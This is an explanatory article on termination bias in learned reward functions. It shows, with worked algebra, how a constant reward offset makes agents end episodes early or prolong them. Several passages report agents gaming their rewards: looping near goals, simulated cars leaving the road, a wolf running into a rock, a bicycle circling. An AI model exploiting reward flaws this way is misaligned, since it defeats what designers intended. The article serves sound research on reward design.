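# Termination bias and reward centring in learned reward functions

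## Learned rewards and the ends of episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more frequent. Usually a person writes the rule that computes the reward. For a task such as driving the way people do, nobody knows quite how to write that rule, so engineers use an algorithm to infer it from recordings of an expert, which may be a person or another program.

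Agents trained on such learned rewards can fail in two opposite ways. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that should copy an expert's path to a goal but instead moves in loops near that path, because every step brings a positive reward and reaching the goal would end those rewards. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite failure in simulated vehicles trained on recordings of real traffic. The vehicles left the road immediately, because each step brought a negative reward on average and leaving the road ended the episode.

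Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, describe two biases that pull an agent towards behaviour the experts did not show. Survival bias is the pull towards prolonging a run, and termination bias is the pull towards ending it by the quickest route. Jena et al. trace both to the training software, which implicitly gives the end state a reward of zero.

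### Rewards, returns and values

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment, such as a car's position, its speed and the traffic around it. An action, a, is what the agent chooses in that state, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The environment responds with a new state and a reward r(s, a), which may be negative. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

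Training aims at the largest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards scaled down. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does the scaling:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a robot crosses a room in three steps. The first two steps each give a reward of −1, and the third, which reaches the goal, gives 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. Practitioners tend to set γ higher. Kostrikov and colleagues treat 0.99 as standard. At that setting, a reward a hundred steps away keeps more than a third of its undiscounted value, so small positive or negative rewards on many distant steps can add up to a large total.

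The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. In the example, the state just before the goal step has value 10. The state before it has value −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the starting state has value −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, which equals the return. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Most learning algorithms use this relation to estimate the value of a step from its reward and their current estimate for the next state, without waiting for the episode to finish. This is called bootstrapping. At the last step of an episode, these algorithms need a rule for the value of what follows.

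### The zero after the end

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive at high speed, writes the usual rule out for a car whose episode ends when it crashes. The number towards which the algorithm adjusts its estimate of Q(s, a) is

y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and c equals 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary step the formula adds the discounted future to the reward. On a collision the factor (1 − c) removes the future altogether and leaves y = r. The resulting Q estimates the discounted rewards up to and including the first collision, and nothing later enters into it.

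Whether an algorithm should count future reward beyond the end of an episode depends on why the episode stopped. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning tasks, and its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* distinguishes two cases. Termination is an end that is part of the task, such as reaching the goal or falling over. Truncation is imposed from outside, typically by a time limit, when the task could have continued. A terminal state has value zero, but at a truncated state the algorithm should still add its estimate of future reward. Older versions of the interface reported both cases with a single "done" signal, and many programmers treated them alike. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm, and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

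The zero is easier to see if we suppose that after termination the agent enters an absorbing state, which every action leads back into, and earns nothing at each further step. The robot's rewards are then −1, −1, 10, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and its return is still 6.2. Kostrikov and colleagues take this device from the standard textbook treatment, where it lets one formula cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not. If each step in the absorbing state earned x instead of zero, the robot's return would change by γ³x/(1 − γ), which is 7.29x. With x = −1, the return would fall from 6.2 to −1.09, even though the robot had taken the same actions.

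Zero is a harmless choice for x when the designer wrote the rewards with it in mind. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the episode terminates when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart reaches the edge of the display. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, every step earns +1 because the goal is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. Dropping the pole needs no separate penalty because the agent loses all the later +1s. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page describes a task in which a car must reach a flag on a hill as quickly as possible, and every step earns −1 until it arrives. In each task, the sign of the reward suits the termination rule and the zero afterwards. With −1 per step in Cart Pole, the best policy would be to drop the pole immediately. According to the documentation for the software library *imitation*,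 people design termination rules by hand for each environment, so the rules carry information about what the designer wanted.

A learned reward comes with no such arrangement, yet Kostrikov and colleagues observe that many imitation algorithms assign zero reward to absorbing states, often without stating it. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, calls this practice incorrect and notes that it biases the agent towards finishing early or never finishing, depending on the sign of the learned reward before the end.

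This is consistent with the Farama Foundation's rule that a terminal state is worth zero, because the two statements concern different situations. The rule is sound when somebody has set the level of the reward function on the understanding that nothing follows the end. When an algorithm has fitted the reward to data, its level may have no such meaning. The software still sets the value of the time after the end to zero by default, which then amounts to an assumption about how being finished compares with taking one more step.

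### Learning a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from examples of behaviour. According to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, most imitation learning is concerned with how an expert acts, while IRL is concerned with why. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the two motives that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave when they set out the problem in 2000. A learned reward could help model how humans and animals learn, and it could give an artificial agent its goal. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour far more compactly than a list of what to do in every state.

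The IRL problem has no unique answer because different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. An algorithm therefore needs a further criterion for choosing among them. The textbook describes most IRL methods as repeating two coupled steps. Typically, one step adjusts the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores better than the agent's, and the other retrains the agent on the adjusted reward.

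That retraining is expensive, because it can mean solving a whole reinforcement learning problem at every round. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should pay for it when the aim is only to copy the expert. Their method, known as GAIL, goes for the policy directly. It borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by setting one network to make fakes and another to detect them. In GAIL the agent's behaviour takes the place of the fakes. The detector is the discriminator, a classifier that receives a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the agent, so their formulas look reversed.) Training runs in a loop:

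1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. Convert D(s, a) into a reward that is higher the more expert-like the pair appears. Several formulas do this, and they differ in whether the reward can be positive, negative or both.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
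5. Go back to step 1, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

Konstantinidis and colleagues built their traffic simulation with expert data from recordings of 36,279 vehicles at eleven locations, including roundabouts and merging lanes. They repeated the training loop 10,000 times with about 880 simulated vehicles each time, which took 43 hours on a single graphics card. The simulator removed any vehicle that collided, left the road or reached the end of its route. Early versions of their vehicles ended their episodes through such removals.

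GAIL worked well enough to become the starting point for a family of methods. On most of the simulated robots that Ho and Ermon tried, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, using demonstrations of about fifty state-action pairs each. On a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tested, while behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's recorded choices, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that many recent papers still propose variations on GAIL.

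GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. Once the agent is indistinguishable from the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so it ranks none above another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) address this problem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's training loop but builds the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator, so that the part left to learn can serve as a reward function after training. They tested it by learning a reward from a four-legged simulated "ant" that ran forwards, then shrinking and disabling two of its legs and training a new policy on the learned reward. The new ant learned to crawl and scored 130. A policy transferred from GAIL scored −59 and did not move forward, while training on the true reward gave 316. In plain imitation, with no change of body or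 surroundings, the two methods performed about equally.

Even under favourable conditions, AIRL recovers the true reward only up to an unknown constant. Adding this constant can change the best policy when the agent's actions decide when the episode ends. Fu and colleagues regard the constant as harmless, arguing that it does not change the best policy, which is true if every episode lasts equally long or for ever.

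The level of the reward also depends on how training is going. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, explain that a weaker discriminator distinguishes real from simulated driving less clearly and so gives higher rewards, while a stronger one gives lower rewards. Vehicles trained against the stronger discriminator therefore have less reason to avoid a crash, even though the traffic recordings are the same. This makes the reward level hard to interpret as evidence of whether a driver would rather continue or stop.

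### Occupancy measure

The theory behind GAIL compares the agent with the expert through the occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t from zero onwards, and P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. For the robot crossing the room, the three pairs along its path have occupancies 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Multiplying each by its reward and adding the results gives −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The expected return of any policy is a sum of this form, so it depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure.

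Ho and Ermon rely on a known result that no two policies share an occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has also matched the expert's policy. They show that GAIL, apart from an optional term that encourages randomness, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures. This divergence quantifies how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

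They prove this for an infinite horizon, in which no episode ends. Occupancies then add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The robot's three steps account for 2.71 of that total, and the absorbing state accounts for the remaining 7.29. If the robot took thirty steps to finish, the split would be 9.58 before the end and 0.42 after it, so the absorbing state's share shrinks as the agent takes longer. Standard implementations of GAIL and AIRL leave that share out. Their discriminators train only on pairs from before the end, and the reward afterwards is zero.

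## Why adding a constant to every reward changes the best behaviour

A learned reward can include an arbitrary constant, as AIRL's does, and its level can drift while the discriminator trains. To calculate how such a constant affects behaviour, we add an offset c, which can be positive or negative, to the reward of every step before the episode ends. The value after the end stays at zero.

### The offset formula

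Take an episode of T steps with rewards r₀, r₁ and so on. With the offset, its return is

G′ = (r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + … + γ^(T−1)(r_(T−1) + c)

Collecting the terms in c leaves the original return G plus c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). Multiplying the sum in brackets by (1 − γ) cancels everything except 1 − γ^T, so

G′ = G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

When γ = 1, adding c to every reward changes the return of a T-step episode by cT. If episode length is random, the change in expected return uses the mean of γ^T (or of T, when γ = 1) instead of a single value.

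For the robot crossing the room at γ = 0.9, adding c to every reward changes the discounted return by 2.71c over three steps and 9.58c over thirty. A positive offset therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative offset favours shorter ones.

With discounting, a constant offset c adds at most c/(1 − γ) to the return, so it matters most when one of the agent's options ends the episode early. At γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.1 adds 0.96 over 10 steps and 8.66 over 200. The totals it adds over 1,000 and 2,000 steps differ by less than 0.001.

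### A choice that reverses

Suppose an agent can choose between option S, which gives two rewards of 3 and then ends, and option L, which gives four rewards of 2 and then ends. Without discounting, S returns 6 and L returns 8, so L is better.

If we subtract 2 from every reward, S gives two rewards of 1 and L gives four of 0, so S now has the higher total, 2 to 0. The subtraction lowers S's total by 4 and L's by 8, because S has two rewards and L has four.

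Discounting does not prevent the reversal. With γ = 0.9, S returns 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 and L returns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 = 6.878. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the returns to 1.9 for S and 0 for L.

The best choice changes where the two returns are equal. Without discounting, 6 + 2c = 8 + 4c gives c = −1, and both options return 4. With γ = 0.9, 5.7 + 1.9c = 6.878 + 3.439c gives c of about −0.765. A smaller penalty is enough with discounting because discounting shrinks L's lead by more than it shrinks the extra penalty on L.

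| Offset c | S, γ = 1 | L, γ = 1 | S, γ = 0.9 | L, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8 | 12 | 7.6 | 10.317 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.878 |
| −0.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.99 | 3.783 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.439 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

The same algebra works for any two options of different length, so some value of c always reverses their ranking. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes how a sufficiently negative c makes it best to terminate as quickly as possible, while a sufficiently positive c makes it best to prolong the episode. In both cases, the offset outweighs the original rewards.

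### When an offset does no harm

If every policy gives the same T, an offset moves every return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the condition that all trajectories from a given state must have the same length, though that length may differ between states. A card game in which every hand lasts thirteen tricks satisfies this.

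Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the best behaviour in a task that never ends. With a discount factor γ below 1, it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, includes an exercise to prove this for an agent moving around a grid. Some moves earn 10 or 5, bumping into the edge earns −1, and all other moves earn nothing. When the agent moves at random and γ = 0.9, the best square has a value of 8.8 and the worst −2.0. Adding 1 to every reward removes all the negative rewards and raises those values to 18.8 and 8.0. The differences between squares stay the same, so the signs of the rewards don't matter in this task.

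Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour when the episode can end, as in the chapter's next exercise, where an agent runs a maze and the episode ends at the exit. Knox and colleagues describe a similar grid world, in which the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. If adding a constant makes the reward per step positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

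Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but the task must be endless under every policy. If the agent can end the episode, or can postpone its end forever, episode lengths differ between policies and the constant can change which policy is best.

An offset can also be useful. In another of the textbook's exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, without discounting, and shows no improvement because every escape returns 1, however long it takes. With an offset of −0.01 per step, an escape after 20 steps returns 0.8 and one after 80 steps returns 0.2, so the offset supplies the preference for faster escapes that the designer had left out. The exit is the only way to end the episode, so the offset cannot push the robot towards anything worse.

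### Continuing or ending

In most tasks, the agent decides whether to end the episode when it reaches a state where it can, rather than choosing between whole episodes in advance. It should end the episode when the value of continuing is less than the value assigned to the end plus any reward for the step that ends it.

Suppose an agent two steps into option L could stop without penalty. Without discounting, continuing is worth 4 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should continue. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes continuing worth −2, while stopping is still worth 0, so the agent should stop.

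*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and dies when the environment stops sending it observations and rewards. The paper shows that, for an agent maximising its return, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero. It proves that the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death if no reward is negative and some available action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action as soon as it can. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the zero after death does not shift with the other rewards.

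Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself further. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

When rewards can be both positive and negative, the value of continuing depends on the agent's skill. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a simulated wolf that gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. Early in training, the wolf learned to run into the rock, which killed it. Suppose that a hunt takes 20 seconds and succeeds with probability p. Ignoring discounting, the hunt is worth 10p − 2 and the rock is worth −1, so the rock is the better choice when p is below 0.1. One of the game's designers mainly blamed too little training, and the wolf did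 learn to catch sheep after more training.

An agent may also end its episodes early because it has not found anything better. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, an agent in a grid world can reach a pit in four steps or the goal in eight, and both end the episode. With γ = 0.95, the pit becomes the best destination only when its reward exceeds 7.774. With a pit reward of 5, the goal was still the best destination, but the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs because the pit was nearer and falling into it ended the episode before the agent could discover the goal. Comparing the trained agent with the computed best policy distinguishes this failure from a fault in the reward.

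Adding a constant to every reward would move that threshold. A goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.1 per step reproduce the figure of 7.774. With these values, subtracting another 0.8 from every reward would make a pit with a reward of 5 the best destination, and the agent would not learn to prefer the goal however much it explored.

### An offset as a value for the end

For γ below 1, the offset formula can also take this form:

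G′ = c/(1 − γ) + [G − γ^T c/(1 − γ)]

The first term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The part in brackets is the return the agent would get from the original rewards if the end of the episode had a value of −c/(1 − γ) instead of zero. Adding c to every reward therefore has the same effect on the best behaviour as lowering the value of the end by c/(1 − γ).

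In the example with γ = 0.9, subtracting 2 from every reward is equivalent to adding a reward of 20 for ending the episode. With that reward, S has a return of 5.7 + 0.81 × 20 = 21.9, and L has a return of 6.878 + 0.6561 × 20 = 20. S leads by 1.9, the same lead as when 2 is subtracted from every reward. At γ = 0.99, an offset of only −0.1 is equivalent to a reward of 10 for ending the episode, however the agent ends it.

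*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends adjusting the value of terminal states when discounting distorts the objective. At γ = 0.99 and +1 per step, an episode of 2,000 steps has a discounted return only 0.004 higher than one of 1,000 steps, although it collects twice the reward. The paper recommends lowering the terminal value when rewards are positive, so that the agent avoids ending the episode, and raising it when rewards are negative, so that the agent ends the episode sooner. This is sensible if a designer chose the signs of the rewards. If the reward is learned and its level is arbitrary, the adjustment would strengthen whichever bias that level had already produced.

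### Offsets that nobody meant to add

Some training algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus at every step for keeping the choice of action random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that an agent stops collecting this bonus when its episode ends. Early termination therefore acts as an additional penalty, which grows with the weight on the bonus. The learning method can thus add an offset to the rewards even when an engineer has set them carefully.

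Spreading a final reward over an episode can have a similar effect. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) considers a reward based on ventilator-free days, a measure of how long a patient manages without the machine. When this reward was given only at the end, it either outweighed the short-term rewards or had too little influence on earlier decisions. Giving such a reward at every step typically makes an agent prefer longer episodes. According to the paper, this reward avoids that problem because it falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length.

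Whether that removes the incentive depends on how the reward falls. If each step of a T-step episode gave a reward of 1 − T/M, where M is the maximum length, the undiscounted total would be T(1 − T/M). This total grows until the episode reaches half the maximum length, so a reward that fell linearly would still favour longer episodes up to that point.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the ranking. If the number is 10, S returns 60 and L returns 80 without discounting, and L still beats S at every other discount factor where it did before. Ending the episode is still worth zero, so its place in the ranking doesn't change either. Any bonus the training algorithm adds must be multiplied by the same number, or its weight relative to the task's rewards will change.

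In utility theory, the formal theory of rational choice, multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant leaves every choice unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) refers to this as the familiar case. But utility theory adds the constant once to each complete outcome, not to every reward along the way. Adding 5 to both returns in the example gives 11 and 13, so L still wins. Adding 5 to every reward adds 10 to S, which has two rewards, and 20 to L, which has four.

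### Rewards that pay for going in circles

The problem of positive rewards encouraging loops is older than adversarial imitation learning. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide an agent during training, which is called reward shaping, and Ng and colleagues traced some of its well-known failures to the form of those rewards. Klassen (2016) gives a bicycle example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on their paper. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting, enough repetitions earn more than reaching the goal.

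Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who ran into the problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The discount factor determines whether such a loop is worth more than finishing. In Klassen's example, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99, so heading for the goal is better. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501, which is more than the agent gets by heading for the goal.

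An offset can create or remove a loop of this kind. Without discounting, repeating a loop increases the total reward if its average reward per step is above zero, and an offset of c raises that average by exactly c. The bicycle's loop averages 0.5 per step, so subtracting 0.6 from every reward would make repeating it lower the total. In the grid world, where each step has a reward of −1, adding more than 1 to every reward makes every loop increase the total. Ng and colleagues proposed restricting the extra rewards to a form called potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy. De Asis and colleagues use it to correct for a constant offset when episodes end.

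## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal about the constant

A constant offset in the reward does harm when the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, so it would help if the data ruled out harmful offsets. An algorithm that fits a reward to an expert's episodes, or to people's choices between video clips, can learn the offset only if changing it changes how likely the data are. This depends mainly on whether the episodes or clips differ in length.

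### Demonstrations of equal and unequal length

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that experts usually take the better path but not always. If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its return:

P = exp(G)/Z

G is the undiscounted return, and Z is the sum of exp(G) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of return makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

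Adding c to every reward adds cT to the return of a path of T steps. If all paths have the same length, the factor exp(cT) appears in every term and cancels:

P′ = exp(G + cT)/Σ exp(G + cT) = exp(G)/Σ exp(G) = P

Every offset then fits the demonstrations equally well. For two paths of different lengths, T₁ and T₂, the ratio of their probabilities keeps a factor that depends on c:

P′₁/P′₂ = exp(G₁ − G₂) × exp(c(T₁ − T₂))

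In the earlier example, option S has a return of 6 over two steps and option L has a return of 8 over four. The model predicts that experts choose L exp(2 + 2c) times as often as S. If they choose L 88% of the time, the best fit is c = 0. If they choose it half the time, the best fit is c = −1. This estimate requires that the experts choose inconsistently and that the other rewards are known. An expert who always took the option with the higher return would show only that c is above −1.

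Ziebart and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the type of road. At the best fit, the model's expected total for each feature equals the average total in the demonstrations. An offset is the weight on a feature that equals 1 at every step, so that feature's total is the length of the path. Fitting the offset therefore makes the model's average episode length match the experts'.

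Suppose an agent can only wait or stop at each step, and the offset c is the only reward. The model's average episode then lasts 1/(1 − eᶜ) steps. Fitting the model to experts who average 5 steps gives c = −0.22, and fitting it to experts who average 20 gives c = −0.05. If the agent has two equivalent ways of waiting, the same 5-step average gives c = −0.92. The model now spreads its choices over more ways to continue, so the offset must be more negative to keep the average episode at 5 steps. The fitted offset therefore depends partly on how the designer listed the actions.

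An agent that simply maximised any of these fitted rewards would stop at the first step, because c is negative. It would match the experts' average episode length only if it also kept the model's randomness.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a constant to real behaviour. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over more than 100,000 miles and treated each destination as an absorbing state with no further cost. The algorithm learned costs for turns and road types, plus a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which helps penalise routes made of many short roads. This offset was safe because reaching the destination was the only way to end the trip.

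### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) ask what unlimited demonstrations could establish in a task that never ends. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for acting randomly. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes the expert's policy π optimal and has v as its value function:

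r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The last term is the discounted average of v over the possible next states. The demonstrations therefore leave n numbers undetermined in a task with n states. Raising v by K in every state raises every reward by K(1 − γ), so the demonstrations do not determine the offset either.

More varied demonstrations can narrow down the reward, but not its additive constant. Cao and colleagues prove that observing experts with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or sometimes just with two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The constant also remains unknown when every episode has the same fixed length, even if the learner knows the final reward. When episodes never end, they note, the constant can't be determined without observing a reward or a value in at least one state. Even if the reward is assumed to depend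 only on the state, demonstrations determine it at best up to an additive constant, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

A terminal state with a known value of zero can supply the missing value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that different kinds of data cannot reveal, and it allows for terminal states. For a similarly noisy expert, the main undetectable change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at terminal states.

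An offset can take this form when the number of remaining steps, T(s), depends only on the current state. The potential is then

Φ(s) = −c(1 − γ^T(s))/(1 − γ)

and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals c at every step. In an endless task, γ^T(s) becomes zero and Φ is the same everywhere. If the agent's actions change the remaining time, this potential no longer works. The tasks in which it works are those in which an offset leaves the best policy unchanged, so with unlimited data from such an expert, any offset that escapes detection is harmless in that task.

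The guarantee does not carry over to a different task. An engineer might learn a reward from recordings of fixed length, which do not determine the offset, and then train an agent whose episodes end when it crashes. The offset would then affect what the agent learns, because its episodes can differ in length.

### Comparisons of clips

Another way to learn a reward is to show people two clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of fitting a reward to their answers, assumes that the log-odds of preferring clip 1 equal G₁ − G₂, the difference between the total rewards in the clips. With an offset, the log-odds become

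(G₁ + cT₁) − (G₂ + cT₂) = G₁ − G₂ + c(T₁ − T₂)

If the clips have equal lengths, the last term is zero, and the answers contain no information about c. If they last 25 and 10 steps, an offset of 0.1 adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one. For two otherwise equally good clips, this raises the predicted chance of choosing the longer one from 50% to 82%.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible step, including the constant, if people answer exactly as the model assumes. Their proof allows comparisons with an empty fragment. The log-odds of preferring a single step to an empty fragment are proportional to that step's reward, so this comparison shows directly whether the step is better than an ending worth zero. A person would probably struggle to answer such a question about one second of driving.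 Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of minimum and maximum clip lengths to future work.

Showing people clips of different lengths may not solve the problem either. Suppose they judge the average quality of a clip and ignore its length. They will then choose equally often between two clips of the same steady quality but different lengths, and the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this only with an offset that brings the clips' reward per step to zero. The fitted offset would reflect how people treat clip length, even if they cared strongly about whether the episode continued.

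In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and they defined a comparison as being between two clips with the same number of steps. With 700 human answers per robot task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Before training on the learned rewards, they shifted them to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed spread. They considered this especially appropriate because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

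Christiano and colleagues also removed all episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, a penalty replaced the rule that ended an episode when, for example, the robot fell over. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so play looked like one continuous episode. They did this so that the agent would learn only from human feedback, not from when episodes ended. The change also made their choice of a zero average reward harmless. If falling over had still ended the episode, a robot that expected below-average, and therefore negative, rewards from then on could have gained by falling.

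### When people judge decisions instead of totals

Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far a clip's actions fall short of the best ones, rather than by total reward. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the goal, a two-step clip that heads towards the goal and one that heads away from it both total −2, but most people would presumably prefer the first. Its regret is 0, while the second clip's is 4, because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to return. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. Comparisons based on total reward may not do so when episode lengths vary.

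Most systems nevertheless fit rewards as if people compared total reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine what such a system learns if people judge by regret instead. It learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where Q* and V* are the values under the best policy. The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for worse ones. If the exact advantage is used as the reward, the optimal policies stay the same, and the highest possible return from every state is zero, which is also the value of ending the episode.

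The learned approximation can be off by a constant, because adding a constant to it does not change how well it fits the comparisons. Suppose the best policy repeats a loop forever instead of ending the episode. The advantages around that loop add up to zero, so without discounting, even a tiny negative offset makes the loop worse than ending the episode.

Knox and colleagues propose including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero for each step in the absorbing state. Without this addition, the sampling procedure discarded any clip in which the episode ended before the last step. A three-step clip that reaches the end on its first step has two absorbing steps, so it contains two fewer copies of the offset c than a clip of three ordinary steps. The offset therefore changes the log-odds between the two clips by 2c, even though they are equally long.

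A test of this idea used simulated raters in 30 random grid worlds. According to the main text, the extra steps made a large difference when an agent trained on the learned advantage as a reward, but no noticeable difference when it chose the action with the highest learned advantage. The plot's caption reverses these two results. The main text is more plausible, since adding the same constant to every action's advantage cannot change which action has the highest. The extra steps also brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

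In a further test, Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the learned advantage in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. They predicted that an agent trained with the advantage as its reward would avoid ending the episode if some loop had a positive total, and would end it if every loop had a negative total. The two uses led to different performance in only 75 runs, and the researchers correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The bias was therefore predictable, but it usually didn't affect performance in these simple worlds.

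Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude in their 2023 preprint that treating the advantage as a reward is not ruinous on average. In the conference version (2024), they limit this conclusion to cases where the designer has dealt with variable episode lengths. They warn in both versions that a bias towards or against termination often remains even with the absorbing steps.

### One score for a whole answer

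This problem usually doesn't arise when training language models. A reward model trained on human comparisons gives one score to a prompt and complete answer. The language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but receives the score only after the last token. Because each episode contains exactly one learned reward, adding a constant c to the reward raises the return of every answer by c, regardless of its length.

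This depends on details of the training set-up. If the software discounted rewards by 0.99 per token, a constant of 1 would add 0.37 for a 100-token answer but only 0.05 for a 300-token one, so raising the constant would favour short answers. If the software scored every unfinished answer zero, the constant would determine whether zero was a good or bad score. The number of rewards would again vary if training added up the scores from every turn of a conversation. Knox and colleagues note that the usual methods treat each turn as a separate task.

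A reward model can still favour long or short answers for other reasons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that summarising models became too brief when trained for factual accuracy and too wordy when trained for summary quality. Adding the same constant to every score would not correct these errors, because they lie in how the reward model scores answers relative to one another.

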